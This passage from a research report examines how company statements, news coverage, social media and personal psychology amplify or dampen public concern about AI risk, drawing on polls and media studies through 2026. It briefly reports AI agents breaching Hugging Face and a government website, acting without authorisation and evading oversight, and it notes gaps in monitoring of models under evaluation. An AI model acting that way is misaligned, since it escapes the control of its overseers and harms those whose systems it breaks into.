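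Other facts are harder to explain if the warnings are marketing. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and postponing a share sale is an expensive way to advertise. Anthropic committed to admitting the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow. The leaders were also contradicting President Trump, whose administration had encouraged rapid development. People with nothing to sell say much the same. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and the employees who described their fears to Mills did so anonymously.

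This evidence does not prove that the warnings are accurate or that commercial motives play no part. A company can postpone a share sale for several reasons, and the evaluators' access was still only a promise when the Associated Press described it. But marketing alone would not easily explain why scientists outside the companies, and employees who risk their jobs, also give warnings. It is more plausible that most of the companies' leaders mean what they say and that their interests affect which risks they talk about.

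The events of September support that reading. OpenAI had already told Australia about the breach when Altman joined the call for a slowdown. The public learned of it from the prime minister, 12 days after Altman joined the call. OpenAI may have had good reasons to finish investigating first. Still, its chief executive was publicly discussing a danger common to the whole AI industry while the company had not publicly disclosed a specific failure of its own agent.

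### How companies attenuate risk

Selective disclosure is the best-documented way AI companies weaken risk signals. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Booth reports that no law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's law, says that an earlier version would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it.

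Fifty deaths is also the threshold in the LEAP panel's question about a major AI incident. Companies must report a disaster or a near miss, but they can choose whether to report the smaller failures that might have warned of it. The Turkish army's helicopter pilots, by contrast, received a report on every accident.

Companies may not know about all their own failures either. The OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored what agents did on its internal coding platform but did not, by default, monitor models being evaluated. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases where its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. The framework should strengthen these signals, though OpenAI still decides what to publish.

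Advertising attenuates concern about AI by surrounding it with pleasant associations. OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement, in February 2025, presented ChatGPT as the successor to fire and the wheel. The effect of such campaigns is hard to isolate, but companies also influence public discussion in ways other than paid advertising. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis examined how the French press and users of X and Facebook discussed AI from 2012 to 2022. The study emphasises the influence of digital companies and the government on this discussion, although critics also took part.

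A company can therefore amplify and attenuate public concern at the same time. In a single week, a person might see a company's advertisement in which its chatbot plans a family holiday and an interview in which the company's head warns of catastrophe.

### Whether public opinion moved in 2026

The best test is a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the summer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives:

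| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Between the second and third polls, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and the leaders of the largest laboratories asked for a slowdown. The share expecting more harm fell by two points, which Quinnipiac describes as a small change. If each poll had about 1,200 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be about four points, so the true change could be anywhere from a six-point fall to a two-point rise. A jump as large as the previous year's 11 points would have been visible.

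That earlier jump came before any of the incidents. Most of it, seven points, matches a fall in the share of people with no opinion. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent. The share who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37 to 51 percent. Worry about work is a more likely cause of the earlier jump than worry about rogue agents.

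However, the question is not ideal for detecting a reaction to the incidents, because someone can be alarmed that an agent broke into a government website and still expect AI to be useful at home. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test, but it seems to have been first asked in September.

Other polls do suggest a rise. A YouGov survey of 18–21 September found American concerns "rising quickly", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in a week of prominent warnings. Neither result can have been a response to the Medicare breach, which was not yet public. They may reflect a brief reaction to the company leaders or a longer trend, since YouGov had already recorded growing American concern about extinction between March 2025 and later that year. Days after the leaders' call, CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down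 but not stop it. The leaders had proposed roughly the same thing, but without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether they persuaded anyone.

Several of the longest-running surveys cannot yet show whether the Hugging Face disclosure affected public opinion. The Pew Research Center asked its question about concern and excitement on 22–28 June 2026, and Gallup asked about harm and good in May, both before the disclosure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) compares February and March with June and July, so its second round also began before the disclosure. The next round of each survey will be a much better test, because all three organisations recruit respondents at random.

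Perhaps the incidents had little effect because most people never heard of them, or because they only confirmed what worried people already believed. The framework would predict a stronger response to an incident with victims. Three Mile Island had no detectable victims either, but people heard warnings of an explosion during the accident, whereas the public learned of both AI breaches after they were over.

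### The direction of each source's influence

The table shows whether each source seems to raise or lower public concern, compared with what experts in general would conclude from the same facts.

| Source | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Famous commentators, 2014 | Amplifies existential risk | Clear on Twitter; almost invisible in British polls |
| Scientists' open letters, 2023–2025 | Amplifies existential risk by making experts look united | British concern rose in 2023, but American concern did not rise after the May statement |
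| Company leaders' warnings, 2026 | Probably amplifies catastrophic risk | Mixed; YouGov found rising concern and Quinnipiac did not |
| Company advertising | Probably attenuates risk in general | Little direct evidence of an effect on opinion |
| Company disclosure | Attenuates the risk from a company's own systems | Strong evidence of delay and missing detail; none on how opinion would have differed |
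| The incidents themselves | Amplifies concern among officials and AI specialists | No clear effect on the general public by the end of September 2026 |

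## News coverage and social media

People usually hear about an open letter or an OpenAI disclosure from a newspaper, a broadcaster or someone they follow online, rather than reading it themselves. The signal can change along the way, depending on how much coverage AI receives, which risks journalists report, whom they quote and how they frame the story. Content analyses, most of which end in 2024 or 2025, give little support to the common complaint that the media spread alarm about AI. In one large sample, most articles about AI mentioned no harm, and North American stories about AI were less negative than stories about other subjects. Researchers know much less about how the coverage affects readers.

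### How much coverage AI receives

Journalists write far more about AI than they did a decade ago, but it is still a small part of the news. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 0.9 percent of *New York Times* articles are about AI. This small share fits AI's low salience in polls, since people are more likely to name a problem they have recently heard a lot about. It does not prove that coverage determines salience, because editors also respond to what their readers care about.

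In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) collected South Korean news about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) from January 2023 to June 2024. The number of articles grew steadily, with sudden spikes. Kim and Jung interpret the spikes as attempts by the media to set an agenda, but they would also occur if many outlets reported the same product launch on the same day.

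OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent, according to *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, an analysis of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-monitoring firm Carma. ChatGPT appeared in 36 percent of all the articles. A failure at OpenAI is therefore likely to receive more attention than the same failure at a company that journalists seldom write about.

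### Which risks journalists report

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most detailed count of AI harms in the news. It covers 31,252 English-language articles on AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries. A language model identified 12,385 of them, about 40 percent, as reporting at least one harmful effect of AI.

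The model then sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 published classifications of AI risk. One article could fall into several categories. Allaham and colleagues give figures for every country in four of the categories, which the table shows as percentages of the articles that reported harm.

| Category | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
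|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation, was the most reported risk in four of the six countries. The United States and South Africa had more articles on social, economic and environmental harm, which includes inequality and damage to jobs. In all six countries, the least reported risk was that people rely on AI too much or lose control over their own decisions. This category made up 9.3 percent of the whole sample.

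The American figures may partly reflect which articles the researchers could download. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified, and the sample comes mainly from free outlets. But two newspapers that charge for access show a similar emphasis. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that articles on generative AI in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed its social and economic effects.

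Allaham and colleagues did not count existential risk separately. They placed AI that escapes human control under "system safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in 20 percent of the American articles that reported harm. The category also includes ordinary defects such as weak chatbot safeguards, so warnings of extinction must have been rarer. If about 40 percent of American articles on AI reported harm, as in the whole sample, the category appeared in about 8 percent of all American AI articles. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024 (2025)*, a thesis on 300 articles from three leading American newspapers, is consistent with this. Journalists mentioned existential risk among other fears, but the main themes included misuse, regulation, work and whether AI was a financial bubble.

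American outlets with different politics also reported different dangers. Malicious use appeared in 43 percent of harm articles from right-wing outlets and 36 percent of those from left-wing outlets, while discrimination appeared in 36 percent and 25 percent, respectively. The kinds of discrimination they covered differed too. Right-wing outlets wrote about AI that was biased against conservatives or portrayed the American founders as people of colour, whereas left-wing outlets described mortgage software that discriminated against black applicants and a wrongful arrest based on face recognition.

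On system safety, right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on the limitations of existing chatbots. Yet in YouGov's polls, liberals have become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, the opposite of what one would expect if people took their fears directly from the outlets on their own side. This only hints that partisan news has a limited influence on such fears, because the right-wing sample was small (roughly 460 articles) and the description of its extinction coverage rests on examples rather than a count.

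News reports also supply the material for databases of AI incidents. In *A unified ontological and explainable framework for decoding AI risks*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) classified 496 incidents from one such database by hand. Psychological harm occurred in 51 percent of them, violations of privacy or equal rights in 48 percent, economic loss in 38 percent and physical harm in 22 percent. Five companies (Facebook, Google, Tesla, OpenAI and Amazon) accounted for half the incidents in which the supplier of the technology was clear.

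Chen and colleagues counted incidents rather than articles, so a fatal car crash reported worldwide has the same weight as a biased image search that a few websites mentioned. An incident database also cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened, so anyone who used it to rank AI's dangers would give existential risk no weight, just as nobody could have found deaths from BSE in the medical records of 1990.

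### How the news ranking compares with experts' rankings

Whether the news exaggerates a risk depends on which experts one compares it with. Allaham and colleagues point out that misinformation ranked only seventh among the risks in the academic papers behind the MIT repository, and conclude that it plays a larger role in the news. But when AI Impacts gave AI researchers a list of possible harms, the spread of false information ranked first. The news therefore amplifies misinformation relative to the academic papers but probably attenuates it relative to the researchers' concerns.

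The academic papers are also an imperfect standard for judging news coverage. They were written to classify risks, so most of them mention many. Malicious use appears in 71 percent of the papers, but that doesn't mean any of their authors consider it the most serious risk. It ranked third in the papers and second in the news, a small difference.

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study is a better comparison because its experts rated severity. Three of the five risks they rated most severe belong to the two categories with the most news coverage. AI-assisted attacks come under malicious use, while concentration of power and reckless competition between developers come under social and economic harm. The main mismatch is AI with dangerous capabilities, which the experts rated most severe of all. It belongs to the system safety category, which American journalists covered little more than half as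 often as social and economic harm.

The agreement may be weaker than it looks, because the news figures group articles about layoffs with articles about a reckless race between AI laboratories as social and economic harm. If most of the articles were about layoffs, the news would have largely missed two of the experts' top five risks.

### Whom journalists quote

The idea that AI news follows the industry's agenda comes largely from a study of British coverage in 2018. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60 percent of the articles in that study were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found much the same.

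*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, published in the two years before ChatGPT's release. Trained coders recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 63 percent of the interpretations, business people 13 percent, scientists 12 percent and politicians 3 percent. Representatives of civil society were the most critical speakers, but journalists seldom quoted them.

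More recent evidence also links industry sources to a favourable tone. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators in the 12,000 articles that Carma analysed. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious about AI, but that articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. The choice of source may not cause this difference, because a reporter writing a short item about a new product may talk only to its maker, and the item would probably be favourable anyway.

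Felix Simon, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, thinks journalists tend to take developers' claims at face value. This attenuates concern about risk when a company is launching a product, but it can amplify concern when company leaders give a warning, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did when they called for a slowdown in September 2026. None of these studies covers that month, so they cannot show whether journalists were as sceptical of the warning as critics wanted them to be of product launches.

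### How journalists frame the story

News articles can report the same facts but leave readers with opposite impressions. Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to measure this in *The Many Morals of AI* by having language models state the moral of each of 8,924 English-language articles about AI in one sentence. The articles were published in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles were more likely to have morals about risk, scepticism and greed, and less likely to have ones about progress or cooperation.

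To test whether this reflected a particular fear of AI, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that their search had returned but that were mainly about other subjects. In North America, the estimated chance that an article was negative was 33 percent for those about AI and 41 percent for those about other subjects. In the other regions, it was 13 to 15 percent for AI and 15 to 25 percent for other subjects. American and Canadian coverage was therefore more negative in general than coverage elsewhere, and a little less negative about AI than about other subjects.

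When Piper and Pearman also compared articles with the same tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15 percentage points to 5. This result is harder to interpret than the comparison with other news. A story about a dangerous AI system is negative because it is about danger, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure.

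Other studies disagree about how positive the coverage is:

- Carma classified 57 percent of its 2025 articles as positive.
- A study described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors (2025)* found that 86 percent of 2,240 articles in German newspapers between 2016 and 2021 presented AI favourably.
- Research summarised in *The guarded engagement loop* found that most headlines worldwide were neutral, and that negative ones outnumbered positive ones among the rest.
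- The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 as more critical than earlier researchers had assumed.

The studies' findings depend on their methods as well as on the years and outlets they cover. Zai and colleagues analysed their newspapers twice, once with human coders and once with software that grouped words into topics. Both methods identified progress as the most common theme, but the human coders rated most of those passages favourable to AI, while the software classified most of them as unfavourable because it did not account for context. Newer language models probably classify text more accurately, but a difference of a few points between two automated studies may still mean very little.

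Framing that ridicules people who worry about a risk can also attenuate concern about that risk. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It also discusses a *Washington Post* article, published a week later, that quoted critics comparing such fears to a religion.

### What South Korean readers talked about instead

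Kim and Jung are among the few researchers who have applied the social amplification framework to AI news and readers' reactions together. They collected 56,468 articles from Naver, South Korea's largest news portal, and up to ten of the most-liked comments on each article, for a total of 68,393 comments. They used software to sort the comments and the sentences of the articles into topics.

The largest news topics were about business: robots, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, the stock market, and how companies were adopting AI. In the comments, however, the most common topic was short selling, which many small investors blamed for falling share prices, followed by a comparison of Apple's and Samsung's phones. Readers also wrote about game regulation, cryptocurrency losses and fake news.

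Kim and Jung then measured how closely the language of each topic resembled the definitions of 22 risks of generative AI. A score of 1 would mean that the two matched completely. They compared the results with the risks that government guidelines emphasised:

| Rank | Government guidelines | News articles | Readers' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks of sensitive information | Cybersecurity (0.58) | Misuse (0.51) |
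| 2 | False output | Misuse (0.56) | Disruption of industries (0.51) |
| 3 | Privacy | Disruption of industries (0.52) | Governance (0.49) |
| 4 | Intellectual property | Governance (0.51) | Job losses (0.48) |
| 5 | Bias | False output (0.51) | Leaks of sensitive information (0.48) |

The study concludes that the media clearly amplified the risks but had limited influence on what the public discussed. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Readers of articles about cloud computing often wanted to talk about their shares, so coverage alone did not determine what they discussed. Job losses ranked in the top five in the comments but not in the articles, which is consistent with the prominence of work in American polls.

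Amplification is harder to find in these data. A high score shows that an article used words associated with cybersecurity, but the article could be an alarming report about hackers or a promotional item about a company that sells protection from them. The scores are also so close together that small changes in the method could reorder the list, and Kim and Jung acknowledge that they have no objective measure of how much either group amplified a risk. People who comment on Naver may also differ from the much larger number who only read.

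### What headlines do to readers

Content analyses cannot show whether coverage changes people's views of AI. North American news is more cautionary than Asian news, and Americans are more nervous about AI than people in much of Asia, but editors may be writing for readers who were already nervous. The German newspapers covered AI favourably, but Brauner and colleagues later found negative views of it among Germans. Carma surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and territories, and in most of them the public was less excited about AI than the coverage suggested.

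In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint, also made in the *Nature* editorial, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in all, randomly assigning what people read so that they could measure its effect. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

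Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, depending on the group. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's capabilities. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much those outcomes would matter.

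The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many tests they ran.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
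| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign that they distracted readers from immediate harms was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

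The results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or misinformation. They do not fully settle the dispute over distraction, because participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for one about biased software, and a minister who sets up an institute for one problem may have no money left for the other. Bryce and colleagues found this kind of crowding out in coverage of the opioid crisis, and a survey of readers could not have detected it.

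The five headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study also differ from years of news coverage. Newspaper readers may forget one alarming story, or get used to such stories after seeing hundreds. Hoes and Gilardi published no follow-up measurements to show whether the effect lasted a week, and they recruited participants from a website that pays people to take part in research.

Stories about harms in people's own lives may have a stronger effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, based on their own tests of messages, that concern rises when people hear about AI's threat to jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they have reason to find out which messages work, but also to defend the strategy they have chosen.

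### Which posts spread on social media

The AI topics people discuss on social media differ somewhat from those in the news. *Method, Mind, and Morality (2026)* finds relatively more discussion of issues such as European law on Twitter, and of products such as smart home devices in the news. An earlier Twitter study by Neri and Cozman showed that warnings from famous people could make existential risk a popular subject there. There is little direct evidence on whether the platforms favour alarming posts about AI.

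Kim and Jung cite a 2024 study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI. Videos that put more emphasis on AI's threat to society attracted more views and comments. Because the sample included only popular videos, the study cannot show how many alarming videos drew few views.

Research on other fears suggests why that matters. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers (2026)* compares TikTok videos that stoke fear about food with other videos on food:

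| Typical (median) video | Fear | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,033 | 2,741 |
| Shares per 1,000 views | 1.42 | 0.61 |
| Days until half the comments had arrived | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Viewers were more than twice as likely to share a frightening video as any other, but far fewer people saw the frightening ones. Multiplying typical views by the typical share rate gives about 1.5 shares for a frightening video and 1.7 for any other. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether alarm spreads faster if they looked only at share rates or only at views. The longer discussion may matter more than share rates or views, since it gives a worry more time to reach new people.

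Anxious posts seem to attract more attention only on some subjects. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics (2026)* found that more anxious posts about privacy risks received more engagement, while anxiety made little difference to posts on everyday topics. The pattern was similar but weaker in communities of content creators, so the study doesn't support the idea that influencers' audiences are especially drawn to alarm. Privacy is one of people's main fears about AI, so the finding may apply to posts about AI, but that is no reason to assume it holds for posts about job losses or extinction.

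None of these studies observed how platforms select the posts they show. A high view count may mean that the recommendation software promoted a video, that people chose to click on it, or that a popular account posted it. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need the platforms' records of which posts users saw and which they ignored.

Attention to AI on social media also tends to be brief. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts about five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. For four of the five, the number of posts jumped when a company released a model or became involved in a scandal, then fell back to roughly its earlier level. Discussion of the fifth, Anthropic's Claude, rose in early 2026 and stayed higher. The largest jump followed the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek,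 rather than an accident. Huynh and colleagues counted mentions without judging their tone, so a jump could consist of excitement, fear or jokes.

They also estimated how much of the reaction to R1 spread from user to user. If people post about an event soon after the accounts they follow have done so, the subject is probably spreading through the network. If many people post at once without earlier posts from those accounts, they are more likely responding to the event itself. Communities that reacted strongly to the release did not always spread the subject strongly among their own members. A surge of posts after an AI incident may likewise come mostly from people reacting separately to the same news rather than spreading alarm to one another.

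## How people interpret what they hear about AI risk

In the framework of Kasperson and colleagues, each person who interprets a headline or post about AI is also an amplification station, the last one before a poll measures their opinion. How strongly someone responds may depend on how much AI frightens them in general, whether they use it, which films they have seen, and whether they can imagine being harmed by it. Researchers have measured some of these influences well and others hardly at all. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, names familiarity, trust and privacy among the main influences, but reports a lack of systematic research on how people form their perceptions.

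### AI's place on the dread and unfamiliarity scales

Three hundred Italian-speaking employees, about half of them in IT, rated seven digital hazards for a study published in 2025. The table shows their average ratings. Higher numbers mean more risk, dread or unfamiliarity.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
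| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard and ranked in the middle for dread. The researchers classed it as both dreaded and poorly understood, as Slovic's group had classed nuclear reactors and DNA technology. Yet the employees rated it safer overall than every other hazard except browsing the internet. This may be because most of the other hazards are crimes, which only cause harm, while generative AI is also useful. The employees may also have been thinking of chatbots at work rather than agents that escape human control.

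Employees who dreaded generative AI more tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but unfamiliarity had almost no relationship with perceived risk (−0.05). Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, found a similar pattern in the ratings they collected for 1,004 hazards, including AI. An underlying dimension that mainly reflected dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.82, but unfamiliarity did not form a clear second dimension.

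*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that novelty matters little, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. The 0.82 figure is consistent with this because it is based on average ratings of different hazards. Among the Italian-speaking employees, dread accounted for only about 22 percent of the variation in how risky individuals thought generative AI was.

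Unfamiliarity may still affect how people respond to accidents. In Slovic's work, it was the better predictor of whether people would take a small accident as a warning, which suggests that an AI incident would cause more alarm than its immediate harm justifies. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed specialists, but the Quinnipiac University Poll recorded no similar jump in alarm among the public.

### Users and non-users

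In some surveys, people who use AI are much less worried about it than people who don't. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, based on 2025 polling, 26 percent of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56 percent of non-users. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a study that Meta partly funded, found that most non-users had negative views of generative AI, while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. But only 6.5 percent of its sample were non-users.

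The gap in worry between British AI users and non-users could exist even if using AI changed nobody's mind, because less worried people may be more likely to start using it. Suppose 41 out of 100 people think AI is a risk to society. If 13 of them start using AI, along with 37 of the other 59, there will be 50 users and 50 non-users. Thirteen of the users (26 percent) and 28 of the non-users (56 percent) will be worried, the same percentages as in the poll.

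Users also differ from non-users in other ways. An analysis of the same polling, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, links regular use to being younger, male and better paid. It also links enthusiasm for AI to trust in public institutions. People with that trust may be more likely to try a new technology and to assume that someone has made it safe.

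How often people use generative AI also varies with the kind of risk they worry about. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports frequent use by 11 percent of people who named job losses as a risk, compared with 21 percent of those who named AI's effect on the climate. Age is a more likely explanation for this gap than the worry itself, since 23 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds were frequent users. Use also differed among people with the same worry. Of those who named mental health as a risk, 12 percent of women and 24 percent of men used generative AI frequently.

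Young Americans' views are hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI reassures people. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) finds that their concern is rising and that they worry about jobs. If young adults are among the heaviest users in the United States, as they are in Britain, using AI has not reassured them much.

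Wider use has not calmed the country as a whole either. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that the share of American adults who had used a language model in the past week rose from 52 percent in early 2025 to 65 percent in May 2026. If using AI reduced worry by as much as the British gap suggests, that 13-point rise would have lowered the share of worried adults by about four points. Instead, the share who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Other influences clearly raised concern, and any calming effect of use was too weak to offset them.

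Using chatbots also gives people new worries. In the May 2026 survey, 51 percent of users said they felt lazy at least some of the time when using a chatbot, 39 percent said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22 percent had felt manipulated. Most users also described benefits, such as learning new things.

Familiarity may raise people's enthusiasm without removing their worries. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) surveyed 291 people online for *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*. Those who said they knew more about AI thought it more valuable to society (a correlation of 0.23) but not significantly less risky. Brauner and colleagues found that perceived benefit counts for more than perceived risk in people's overall judgment of AI, so users could be more positive than non-users even if they saw just as much danger.

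### Harm to oneself and harm to others

In one profession, AI users were more worried than non-users about some risks. *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that 73 percent of dermatologists who used AI were concerned that patients would misdiagnose themselves or become anxious, compared with 54 percent of non-users. Users were also more concerned about non-dermatologists using such tools (55 percent versus 41 percent). Concern about AI errors was similar in both groups. Perhaps using AI had taught the dermatologists how easily an untrained person could misread its answers. They also have a professional interest in keeping skin diagnosis to themselves, though non-users share that interest.

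Many members of the public likewise seem to expect AI to harm other people's jobs more than their own, as Gallup's figures suggested. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar contrast from two other polls. Seventy-one percent of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, while 32 percent of workers thought it would lead to fewer opportunities for them. The first question was about concern over permanent job loss and the second about expecting fewer opportunities, so the contrast does not prove that people are biased.

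A better test of bias is to ask people to compare their own risk with that of similar people. The Italian-speaking employees did this for digital threats in general. Accurate answers should have averaged close to "equally at risk", because a group can't all be safer than people like themselves. Instead, the employees thought they were less at risk than people of the same age and IT skill. This bias was twice as large among IT staff as among the others, so expertise did not prevent it. People who think about AI this way can believe a warning and still assume it applies to someone else.

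That assumption is harder to maintain when the harm seems close. In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 60 percent of students were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI.

### Rebellious machines in fiction

Films showed dangerous AI long before anyone could use a chatbot, and some researchers blame them for today's fears. In *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), Hilliard and two co-authors begin with *I, Robot*, a 2004 film about a robot rebellion, and claim that such stories have fuelled "mass hysteria". As evidence, they cite the almost 34,000 people who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, but they did not measure whether films caused the signatories' fears.

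Trippenbach and colleagues think films can also have the opposite effect. Films help people imagine losing control of AI, but audiences who see many killer robots and charismatic heroes may come to regard the whole subject as fiction. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it either.

The closest measured evidence on how films affect concern about AI comes from short stories about AI causing harm. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern before and after. Every story raised concern. Stories with an identifiable victim raised it slightly more than stories about statistical victims (by 0.06 on the concern scale), apparently because readers found them more vivid. A film is far more vivid than a short text, but viewers may not connect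 a fictional robot with the chatbot on their phone.

Interviews suggest that some people picture AI as a conscious rival. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, describes participants who argued that AI thinks on its own and could one day "take over". Their fears eased when they read that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and has no awareness. The institute counts this as a success because it wants people to concentrate on bias and other current harms. But this explanation is a poor reason to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI. The argument from instrumental convergence, for example, concerns the goals an AI system pursues and does not require the system to be conscious.

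### Why catastrophe may be hard to take in

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction may not move people: people defensively minimise or reject reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three would attenuate concern about catastrophic risk. The supporting research comes from other fields, such as cancer care and advertising, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not test any of the three on AI.

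An October 2025 survey tested which messages about AI people find motivating. In it, 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18. In each set, they chose the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last overall.

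A study that only ranks messages against each other is useful to a campaigner deciding what to put on a leaflet, but it is weaker evidence about perceived risk. A warning of extinction could rank last and still alarm everyone who reads it. People may also prefer to sign a petition about jobs because they think a politician can do something about them.

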